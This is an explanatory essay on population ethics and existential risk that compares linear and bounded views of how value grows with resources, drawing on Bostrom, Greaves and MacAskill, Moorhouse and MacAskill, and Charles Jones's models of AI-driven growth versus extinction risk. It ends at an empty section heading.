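# Whether vastly better futures are achievable, and what that means for reducing existential risk

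## What the claim says and how it enters the argument

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out, or that it survives but permanently loses most of what it could have become. Many people who want the world to make reducing such risks a high priority rely on the claim that some of the futures open to humanity are many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) better than the world as it is. If so, even a very small reduction in the chance of losing those futures is worth a great deal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that, on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value.

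The claim involves both physics and ethics. How much more matter and energy a civilisation spread across many stars would command is a physical question, but the answer doesn't settle the ethical question of whether that civilisation would be proportionally better. The useful question is therefore whether the greatest achievable value levels off as resources grow and, if so, at what level. The level matters at least as much as whether value levels off at all, as Andreas Mogensen told fellow philosopher William MacAskill in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025).

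The value–resources curve shows the greatest value anyone could achieve with a given amount of resources (matter, energy and time). On a linear view, the curve is a straight line, so doubling the resources doubles the achievable value, with no upper limit in principle. On a bounded view, no outcome can exceed some fixed amount of value, so the curve has to flatten. The level at which it flattens is the upper limit, or H.

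The straight line comes most naturally from the total view in population ethics, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the wellbeing in it. If twice the resources support twice as many people at the same level of wellbeing, the sum doubles. A bounded view can start from the same sum. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, gives the example of bounded total utilitarianism:

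V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Here each v is one individual's wellbeing, and f is a function that always increases but never exceeds a fixed limit. On this view, more wellbeing is always better, but each further increase adds less value.

Anyone who holds a bounded view must also specify whether the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, including any alien civilisations, or only to the value that humanity adds. The second kind is a difference-making bound. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. Under a difference-making bound, only what happens inside the bubble counts towards the limit, however many other bubbles the ocean contains. H in the arithmetic below is a difference-making bound.

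### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Extinction is the most obvious existential catastrophe, but defining the term as human extinction raises three problems, which the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) discusses in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so Greaves counts only early extinction as a catastrophe. Second, it would not matter from an impartial standpoint if other beings replaced *Homo sapiens*, provided they had the same morally important properties (Greaves names intelligence and sentience). Third, people could survive some events that are about as bad as extinction. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might use technology to hold power permanently.

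An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. Greaves leaves "drastic" vague: the threshold might be the loss of 90 per cent of the expected value of humanity's future, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

Expected value is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. The definition uses it for a practical reason. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and looks permanent. If only an actual loss of most of the future's value counts as a catastrophe, nobody living under the regime can be certain that one has happened, because the regime might still fall. Greaves favours something close to a definition by loss of *expected* value, which lets people call the takeover a catastrophe when it happens.

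Philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves mentions approaches to population ethics that look at how outcomes affect particular people, under which it is unclear how bad extinction would be. Greaves also mentions views that give so much priority to preventing suffering that a human future may not be worth having. The total view easily explains why extinction would be bad, but other views can also support that conclusion.

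### Putting numbers on "better"

Saying that one future is a thousand times better than another requires a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill base theirs on comparisons between gambles, with the value of extinction set at 0. Future A is twice as good as future B if a 50–50 gamble between A and extinction is exactly as good as getting B for certain. More generally, if a gamble with probability p of A, and extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as getting B for certain, then B has p times the value of A.

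This works only for moral views that rank gambles in a sufficiently orderly way, which here means satisfying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard foundation of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.
- Continuity: for any prospect ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
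- Independence: mixing the same third prospect, with the same probability, into both sides of a comparison does not change which side is better.

Some reasonable views don't meet this requirement, for instance because they treat certain pairs of outcomes as incomparable. But non-consequentialists can use the method too, because a person can rank outcomes in this way and still deny that one should always bring about the best outcome.

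On this scale, any claim about how much better one future is than another is also a claim about which risks are worth taking. Take common-sense utopia, Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of a free, happy and abundant civilisation of about a hundred billion people, living on Earth or beyond. By definition, someone who thinks the best feasible future is a million times better than this also thinks it right to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a two-in-a-million chance of that future, with extinction as the other outcome. Anyone who finds the gamble too dangerous must reject either the million-to-one ratio or one of the axioms.

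Philosophers call the extreme version of this pattern fanaticism, which means preferring a chance of an enormous good to the certainty of a large one, however tiny the chance. A linear view leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to the resources one can imagine, but a bounded view avoids it because the good cannot keep growing enough to make up for an ever smaller chance of getting it.

With extinction set at 0, the scale still needs a unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign 1 to a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so a mostly-great future is one that scores at least 0.5. This unit is useful for asking how much of their potential the survivors would realise, but it can mislead. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren or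 hollow. The present world, even with all its harms removed, may be worth no more than that on this scale.

The present-world century (the value of one century of the world as it now is) is a more convenient unit for comparing the future with the present. Using it requires assuming that the present world is better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. They do not conclude that the world is worse than extinction, but someone who did would need a different unit.

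### From value to the case for reducing risk

Value enters the argument through a single product:

gain from lowering existential risk = fall in probability × (value if humanity survives − value if it does not)

"Survives" here means "avoids every kind of existential catastrophe", including those that leave people alive. If the catastrophe is extinction, the last term is 0 and the gain is the fall in probability times the value of survival. A permanent dystopia might have a little positive value, which would make the gain smaller, or negative value, which would make it larger.

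Forethought reaches the same product by a longer route, which also brings out what it omits. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future given that humanity avoids it, with catastrophe counted as 0. Compare some action x with a baseline b in which the same time or money goes to waste. The action's whole effect on expected value is

PₓKₓ − P_bK_b = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

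The term (Pₓ − P_b)K_b is the product above, the change in the chance of survival multiplied by the value of survival. Forethought calls it "existential impact". The other term covers trajectory change, a lasting improvement in the value of the future that does not come from preventing an existential catastrophe. An action can score well on one term and badly on the other.

K is an average over everything that might happen after humanity survives, whereas the value–resources curve shows only the best that could happen. Even if humanity could reach a future worth 10^22 present-world centuries, survival is worth that much only if the survivors would very probably reach that future. If one surviving future in a million gets there and the others are each worth one present-world century, K is about 10^16, which is still astronomical. If the best achievable future is worth only 1,000 present-world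 centuries, the same odds make K about 1.001. A low probability of reaching the best future therefore does little harm to the argument if that future is valuable enough, but leaves almost no extra value if the best future is more modest.

### An illustration with three curves

How much hangs on the upper limit is easiest to see with numbers. The example below is an invented illustration, not a model from the literature. Let R be the resources under civilisation's control as a multiple of today's, with duration held fixed at one century, and let the greatest achievable value be

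V(R) = H(1 − e^(−R/H))

For small R the curve is almost the straight line V = R, so if H is large, ten times today's resources are worth about ten times as much. The curve bends as R approaches H, and beyond that it rises towards H without reaching it. As an example, R could be 10^22, roughly the number of star systems in the accessible universe (the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach). The example generously assumes that survivors would put all of these resources to the best use and that the alternative is extinction. In it, some project lowers existential risk by one in a million.

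| Upper limit H | Value of survival, in present-world centuries | Gain from the project, in present-world centuries |
|---|---|---|
| None (V = R) | 10^22 | 10^16 |
| 10^9 | 10^9 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00001 |

For comparison, a policy that made the present century one per cent better, and had no later effects, would add 0.01. With no limit, the risk project is better by a factor of a billion billion, and with a limit of a billion it is still 100,000 times better. With a limit of 10, it is a thousand times worse. Its gain is then 0.00001 of a century, which is nearly nine hours of the whole world's life, or about eight million person-years for a population of eight billion. That might well justify a public project, but it is no longer large enough to outweigh every alternative.

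The gain in the table follows whichever is smaller, H or R. For this formula, V always lies between 63 and 100 per cent of the smaller one. When H is 10^9, the curve bends very sharply and almost all of the accessible resources lie on its flat part, yet the argument for reducing risk is still much closer to the linear case than to the case where H is 10. A limit of 10^30 would make no practical difference, because civilisation would run out of stars long before the curve began to bend.

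People who disagree about H should therefore also care about different facts. If value is linear, learning that only a millionth of those star systems are within reach would cut the estimated gain a millionfold, but if H is 10^9, it would leave the estimate unchanged.

A curve with no upper limit doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Suppose value grew logarithmically with resources, as V = log₂(1 + R). Value would then have no upper limit, and today's world would have a value of exactly 1. But at R = 10^22 the curve reaches only about 73, far below the bounded curve with H at 10^9. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside unbounded curves that grow more slowly than linearly because they consider them less plausible than bounded ones. Still, the example is a reason to look at a curve's height over the range civilisation could reach before asking how it behaves at infinity.

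### Five views

On the linear view, achievable value grows in proportion to resources, so survival has astronomical value. Others place H so low that a good civilisation of modest size, such as common-sense utopia, would already have most of the achievable value. A third view is that value levels off, but at a limit far above its present level, which preserves much of the case for reducing existential risk. Another doubt is that vast futures may be possible while the expected value of the future is modest, especially if humanity is not in a time of perils, a period of high existential risk that will soon give way to permanently very low risk. Some also think that the larger shortfall is in how good the future would be if humanity survived, so trajectory change may offer more than further reducing existential risk.

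## The view that value grows with resources, so survival is worth an astronomical amount

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say that going from peace to the first war is worse than going from the first war to the second. Parfit believed that going from the first war to the second is very much worse.

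With today's population of about eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. If only the present generation counts, going from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as going from the first war to the second. But Parfit also counted everyone who could live later. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and he expected the Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years. If the survivors of the first war rebuilt, almost all of civilised history could still lie ahead, whereas the second war would end it. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, call this the long-run argument.

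Parfit's argument requires a long future and survivors who recover, but it doesn't require the linear view. Someone who thinks that value levels off at 1,000 present-world centuries can agree with Parfit, because losing 1,000 such centuries is still far worse than losing most of one generation. The linear view adds a claim about how much worse extinction is, and the numbers behind that claim come mostly from Bostrom.

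### How many lives the stars could support

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom asked what humanity loses for each year in which it leaves the stars unused. He wrote for utilitarians who want the greatest total wellbeing, and he counted lives in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. His cautious estimate allows only for biological people:

10^13 stars × 10^10 people per star = 10^23 people

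Bostrom uses a rough astronomical figure for the number of stars and supposes that an average star would support slightly more people than the Earth does now. Since few stars have a planet like the Earth, most of these people would presumably live in artificial habitats. He also assumes that settlers could reach the whole supercluster, which is modest if current estimates are right that billions of galaxies are within reach.

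The total is the number of people alive at any one time. If each person lives for about a century, the total is also the number of lives per century, so a billion years of settlement would contain 10^30 lives.

Bostrom's larger estimate replaces bodies with computers:

10^42 operations per second per star ÷ 10^17 operations per second per mind = 10^25 minds per star

10^25 minds per star × 10^13 stars = 10^38 minds

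Here he assumes that engineers could build planet-sized computers powered by starlight, that 10^17 operations per second are enough to reproduce a human brain, and that simulating these minds' surroundings would take little extra computation. He also relies on the philosophical claim that a computer carrying out the same processes as a brain would have the same experiences. If that is false, the larger estimate falls to zero, leaving only the biological one. Both estimates use the same stars, so the factor of 10^15 between them comes entirely from assumptions about minds and computers.

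Bostrom assumes these lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, because most people think present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. On the total view, value is then proportional to the number of lives, and so to the number of stars.

### Why Bostrom favours safety over speed

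Numbers of this size seem to be a reason to hurry, since on the biological estimate each second of delay loses about 30 trillion potential lives. An earlier version of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* works out what a year's head start would be worth. If progress arrives a year early and civilisation still ends on the same date, history gains a year at its final level of progress and loses a year at its present level. If 10^17 people are alive at the end, with lives ten times as good as today's, that extra year is worth more than a hundred thousand times the whole lives of everyone now alive. If faster progress also brings the end forward by a year, there is no such gain.

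Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed. Stars last for billions of years, so a delay cuts a thin slice off a very long period, while extinction removes the whole period. Suppose that a settled universe would produce value v per year for T years, and that humanity has a probability p of getting there. Then:

cost of a delay of d years = p × v × d

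gain from one more percentage point of survival = 0.01 × v × T

These are equal when d = 0.01 × T ÷ p. If T is a billion years and p is close to 1, one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's figure in the paper is "over 10 million years", which fits a period somewhat longer than a billion years. If T is ten billion years, the delay rises to 100 million years. If p is also only 0.5, it doubles to 200 million, because a delay loses no value if humanity never reaches the stars.

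The value per year, v, cancels out of the calculation, so safety would beat speed even if the settled universe were only slightly better than the present world, provided that it lasted as long. The preference for safety is even stronger if value is bounded. A civilisation with far more resources than it needs to approach the upper limit would lose almost no value by missing a few million years of starlight, but it would still lose all its future value if it went extinct. Astronomical value is needed to compare safety with good causes that have nothing to do with the future of civilisation.

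*Astronomical waste*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, reaches the same ranking from physics. The universe is about ten billion years old, so its resources probably decay by no more than about one part in ten billion per year. A decade of delay then wastes about a billionth of the attainable value. A 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade wastes a thousandth of it, a million times as much. The entry also notes that Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for the value lost through delay, whereas later writers often use it for the value lost by never settling space at all.

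In 2002, Bostrom had already turned this priority into a rule called Maxipok, which is to maximise the chance of an outcome without existential catastrophe. But to compare safety with malaria control, a government or donor also needs an estimate of how much reducing existential risk is worth.

### From future lives to a cost per life

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom left out both space settlement and simulated minds. A billion people living on the Earth for a billion years would live 10^18 years between them, or 10^16 lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^−8, would then be worth

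10^16 lives × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

or a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects among other things that this must mean a fall in the risk over the whole billion years, most of which people today cannot control.

Other researchers divided the cost of particular projects by the expected number of lives or years of life saved. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2007 calculation by Jason Matheny in which $20 billion of asteroid defence saves an expected eight billion years of life, at $2.50 each. For pandemics, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed in 2017 that $250 billion would cut the risk of a biological extinction by one per cent of its existing level, and that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years if humanity avoided extinction. Their estimates under three models of the risk, listed by Thorstad,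 range from 12.5 cents to $1,600 per year of life. All three models assume the same size of future, so the range comes from great uncertainty about the probability of an extinction-level pandemic.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the fullest version of this argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. To estimate how many people might live in that future, Greaves and MacAskill use six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, each with a length in centuries and a number of lives per century.

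| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

The totals differ so much that the largest scenario taken at all seriously dominates the average. A 0.01 per cent chance that biological people fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 expected lives, which makes the exact odds of the Earth-only scenarios almost irrelevant. Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. They also run their calculations with a low estimate of 10^18, equivalent to a one-in-a-billion chance of the biological Solar System scenario and no chance of anything larger. Their restricted estimate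 of 10^14 leaves out space and digital minds. This figure is not especially pessimistic, since the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches it from a 0.1 per cent chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth until it becomes uninhabitable in a billion years.

Their calculation for asteroids shows the method. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid at least ten kilometres wide hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a one per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids would then reduce the risk of extinction by

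(1 ÷ 150,000,000) × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 3.3 × 10^−12

at a cost of at most $1.2 billion. That is about 3 × 10^−19 for every $100, and multiplying by 10^24 future lives gives roughly 300,000 lives. Their benchmark for doing good in the near future is the distribution of bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000.

| Lives saved per $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
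|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard, NASA's asteroid survey (past spending) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The prices in cents that critics quote come from these estimates. Thorstad says that Greaves and MacAskill put early asteroid detection at 14 cents per life. The figures in their June 2021 paper give 20 cents, and only on the low estimate. On the restricted estimate the same survey cost $2,000 per life, and on the main estimate each dollar saved five million lives. Such low prices therefore depend on giving at least a tiny probability to a civilisation that outgrows the Earth.

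On the restricted estimate, further asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness both do worse than bednets, though preparedness comes close. Of the options still open, only AI work does better, and its estimate is the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent one per cent of such catastrophes. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of this work, and rely on expert judgement and what they regard as conservative guesses.

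The columns also show the effect of an upper limit on value. At ten billion lives per century, 10^14 lives are worth 10,000 present-world centuries. If value levelled off there, results could be no better than those in the restricted column, even if humanity settled every galaxy within reach. With a much lower limit, H at 10, the AI row would still give 0.1 lives per $100, four times as many as bednets, if the guesses about risk and spending were right.

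The Spaceguard row gives the average effect per dollar of the $71 million the survey had cost by 2012, and Greaves and MacAskill expect further asteroid work to achieve less per dollar. The other rows estimate what additional money would achieve, given how little the world was spending on these risks when Greaves and MacAskill wrote. The two are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already devoted a tenth of its output to the best long-term projects. Similarly, Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, think the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. A more expansive form, on which the far future would still dominate most decisions after the world had invested heavily in it, needs further support.

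### Why separate regions might add up

All of these calculations give a life in a distant galaxy a billion years from now the same weight as a life on Earth today. Supporters of the linear view defend this equal weighting on moral grounds. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that when something happens does not affect its moral importance. Pain hurts just as much in another galaxy, so distance in space seems no more relevant than distance in time.

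Rejecting this claim about time would greatly change the results. If wellbeing continued at a constant level forever but its weight fell by one per cent every year, everything after the next century would carry only about 37 per cent of the total weight. Greaves and MacAskill say they know of no moral philosophers who would defend such a discount.

Equal weight for every life is still not enough for a straight line, because bounded total utilitarianism gives lives equal weight too before it flattens the total. The linear view needs separability, the principle that the value a region adds does not depend on what exists elsewhere. Take two regions, A and B, that have no effect on each other, and count an empty universe as 0. Separability means that

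V(A and B) − V(B) = V(A)

so V(A and B) = V(A) + V(B). Adding more regions in the same way makes n equally good regions worth n times as much as one. If each needs the same resources, value grows in proportion to resources.

Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models how fast the value of civilisation could grow. If settlers spread from the Earth at a steady speed, they occupy a sphere whose volume increases with the cube of its radius. In his model, the potential value of civilisation therefore grows, in the long run, with the cube of time.

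The same reasoning applies to periods of history. In their earlier version, Greaves and MacAskill use separability over time to write the difference in expected value between two actions as

t × ΔS + (T − t) × ΔL

where t is the length of the near future, T is the length of the whole future, and ΔS and ΔL are the average differences the choice makes per unit of time in the near and the far future. With a one per cent chance of a billion more years, the far future is about 100,000 times as long, in expectation, as the next century. An action can then have its main effect there even if its average effect per year is only slightly more than a hundred-thousandth as large.

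Parfit's objection to the average view supports separability. On that view, an outcome is better when average wellbeing is higher, so whether it is good to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Parfit thought Egyptology could not be relevant to that decision. Similarly, if the value of the whole universe is bounded, how much good a new settlement adds would depend on how many flourishing aliens exist in places nobody will ever see. A difference-making bound removes the dependence on aliens, but the value of a new settlement would still depend on how much humanity had achieved elsewhere, including in the distant past.

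Supporters of a bounded view can reply that the Egyptians would never change which of two certain outcomes is better. Bounded total utilitarianism still ranks certain outcomes by total wellbeing, so a galaxy's future is better if it contains more wellbeing, whatever happens in other galaxies. How much better it is can vary, but that matters only for choices under risk.

The linear and bounded views can rank gambles differently. Suppose a coin toss will decide the fate of two galaxies that can never interact. In the first gamble, both flourish on heads and both stay empty on tails. In the second, exactly one flourishes, and the coin decides which. Each galaxy has a 50 per cent chance of flourishing in either gamble, so the gambles are equally good on the linear view. On a bounded view, the second is better if the galaxies are large enough that a second flourishing galaxy would add less value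 than the first. If each galaxy supplies resources equal to H, the earlier formula, V = H(1 − e^(−R/H)), gives a value of 0.63H for one flourishing galaxy and 0.86H for two. The first gamble then has an expected value of 0.43H, compared with 0.63H for the second.

Many people would probably choose the gamble that guarantees one flourishing galaxy. A supporter of the linear view can attribute some of this caution to habit. In ordinary life, survivors in one place can help or resettle another, so it is worth making sure that somebody survives. No such help is possible in this example, and the inhabitants of the second galaxy would gain just as much from their lives whether or not the first was empty. On the linear view, only that gain counts. People who would still sacrifice something to avoid the all-or-nothing gamble must reject the form of separability that makes the curve a straight line.

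### Support from outside utilitarianism

Parfit thought that others besides utilitarians should regard extinction as much worse than a war that killed 99 per cent of people. Those who see little value in the mere sum of happiness, and care most about science, art and moral progress, could agree with him because the highest achievements in these areas would probably come in future centuries.

Bostrom's 2013 paper lists more moral views that support reducing existential risk. The philosopher Robert Adams bases ethics in this area on a commitment to humanity's future as a vast shared project, which an existential catastrophe would end or drastically shrink. If satisfying preferences is what matters, such a catastrophe would be bad because it would frustrate many strong ones. People who think informed democratic deliberation should settle public policy would favour reducing the risk if, as Bostrom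 finds plausible, most people would support this after reflection. He also suggests that the living may have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them, and notes that many religious traditions would deplore humanity's self-destruction.

*Astronomical Waste* also discusses a view close to utilitarianism, on which the only people who count are those who exist now or will exist whatever anyone does. This view also gives a reason to prevent extinction, which would kill the people who count, but it gives more weight to the speed of technological progress, because those people might not live long enough to benefit if progress is slow.

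These views support giving existential risk a high priority, but most of them do not imply that survival is worth an astronomical amount. A duty to hand on an inheritance does not become a trillion times stronger when astronomers find a trillion more stars, and the preferences of people now alive do not count for more because their descendants might settle more planets. It is less clear whether the value of science and art grows with resources. If every settled world produced its own great works and each counted in full, their value could also grow in proportion to the number of worlds. But a second galaxy might add very little if what matters is how great the best achievements are, as Parfit's wording suggests.

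## The view that a good civilisation of modest size would already have most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people can choose among many cultures and do almost anything that does not harm others. People settle conflicts by bargaining instead of war, science advances without endangering the world, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. But the civilisation stays within the Solar System, so it uses only one of the roughly 10^22 star systems humanity could reach. On the linear view, it misses almost all the value that was possible.

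Most people would probably find that verdict odd. Forethought asks whether any future could be so good that a 0.1 per cent chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. By common-sense standards, no future could be that good. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (2025) consider a gamble with much better odds, a 10 per cent chance of a best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuitions still strongly favour the utopia, though they ultimately think those intuitions are mistaken.

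Refusing the 0.1 per cent gamble implies only that no future is more than 1,000 times as good as common-sense utopia, and refusing the 10 per cent gamble implies only that none is more than ten times as good. Someone who thinks common-sense utopia already has most of the achievable value must also refuse a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Many people would refuse that too, but the choice is harder.

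Moorhouse and MacAskill describe one outlook that would support the refusal, which they call "easygoing liberalism". Someone with this outlook cares mainly that people can live the lives they want, and doesn't much mind which lives they choose. On this view, abundance and freedom are more or less enough for a mostly-great future.

### The St Petersburg game

An upper limit on value also solves an old puzzle about gambling. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays 2, heads on the second pays 4, heads on the third pays 8, and the prize keeps doubling. The expected prize is

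(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. If the prizes are present-world centuries and value has no limit, anyone who maximises expected value should give up any guaranteed future, however good, for one chance to play. Yet half of all games pay only 2, and only one in 1,024 pays more than 1,024.

If no outcome can be worth more than 1,024 present-world centuries, the first ten tosses still contribute 1 each. The longer runs have a combined probability of 1 in 1,024 and each is worth 1,024, so together they contribute 1 more, and the game is worth 11. A limit of about a billion (2^30) would make it worth 31. The puzzle is therefore a reason to accept some upper limit, but not to prefer a low one. The case for a low limit has to come from intuitions about futures such as common-sense utopia.

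### What a low limit implies for existential risk

Bounded total utilitarianism, which puts total wellbeing through a bounded function f, gives the view a formal version. Forethought's example of f is tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, which is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out at 1. If S is the total wellbeing in a future, measured in present-world centuries, a version with limit H is

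V = H × tanh(S ÷ H)

This example uses H = 10 and assumes that each life in common-sense utopia would be twice as good as a life now. Common-sense utopia has about 12.5 times today's population, so each century of it would contain as much wellbeing as 25 centuries of the present world.

| Future, followed by extinction | Total wellbeing S | Value V when H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One more century like the present | 1 | 1.0 |
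| One century of common-sense utopia | 25 | 9.87 |
| One century of such a utopia in all 10^22 star systems | 2.5 × 10^23 | 10 |

Settling the rest of the accessible universe adds 0.13. Survival is still worth far more than most of the things governments argue about. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about 0.1 present-world centuries, or ten years of the whole world's life, which is ten times as much as making the present century one per cent better.

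On this view, a project must cut the risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point to match that one per cent improvement. On the linear view, with all 10^22 star systems in use, a cut of one part in 10^24 would be enough.

If the limit is low and nearly every civilisation that survives comes close to it, later generations have little to gain from better values or institutions, so people who care about the long term should concentrate on survival. Forethought examines this argument as a possible defence of Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but rejects it because of the problems with low limits described below.

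### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has calculated how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth, and his answer depends heavily on whether utility has an upper limit. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models an advanced AI that raises consumption per person by 10 per cent a year but has a one per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the risk figure. In the model, society chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good.

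Each further year brings more consumption and puts every life at risk again. The best time to stop is when

u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the utility of a year lived at that level, and u′(c) is the utility of a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. In the United States it is now about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, so society should run the AI until the ratio reaches 10.

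How long that takes depends on the shape of u, which Jones varies with a parameter, γ. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. Utility is logarithmic and unbounded when γ is 1, but bounded when γ is 2 or 3. Jones sets today's consumption at 1 and adjusts each curve to give today's ratio of 6.

| Utility of a year of life | Stop when consumption has grown to | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
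|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln c (γ = 1) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 7 − 1/c (γ = 2) | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 6.5 − 1/(2c²) (γ = 3) | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

On the middle curve, a year of life has a utility of 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would improve it by only a sixth. Jones (2025) remarks in a set of slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. People who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for such a small gain.

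The willingness to take a 33 per cent risk depends heavily on the assumption that the yearly risk is one per cent. If it is two per cent, the right side of the equation falls to 5, which is already below 6, and society should switch the AI off at once on all three curves.

Jones also has a fuller model in which the extinction risk comes all at once and consumption would grow by two per cent a year without AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

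| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 1 or lower, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1.

The last column shows how Jones's assumption differs from bounded total utilitarianism. Jones limits how much one person can benefit from consumption in one year, but adds up people and years without limit. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the extra years count in full. In a simpler example, he assumes that the number of births is constant and the future is not discounted. Longer lives then double the population, and a utilitarian should accept a risk of up to 50 per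 cent to get them.

Bounded total utilitarianism also limits total value. With the limit H at 10, doubling the wellbeing in a century of common-sense utopia raises its value from 9.87 to just under 10, which justifies a risk of only about 1.3 per cent. A low limit on total value therefore favours caution even more than Jones's bounded curves do.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objects that the low figures follow almost directly from the assumption, because people who don't care much about enormously wonderful futures won't give up much to reach them. The objection is fair, since the model can't establish whether utility is bounded. Jones offers the model as a way to see which assumptions matter.

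In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) shows how much spending bounded utility can justify even if future generations count for nothing. He assumes that γ = 2 and that AI has a one per cent chance of causing extinction in about ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Official American estimates value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a one per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

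With these figures, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the original 15.8 per cent rises to 29.5 per cent. Large public spending on survival can therefore be justified without assuming that the future has astronomical value, provided the risk is not tiny and spending reduces it meaningfully.

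### Where the limit would have to lie

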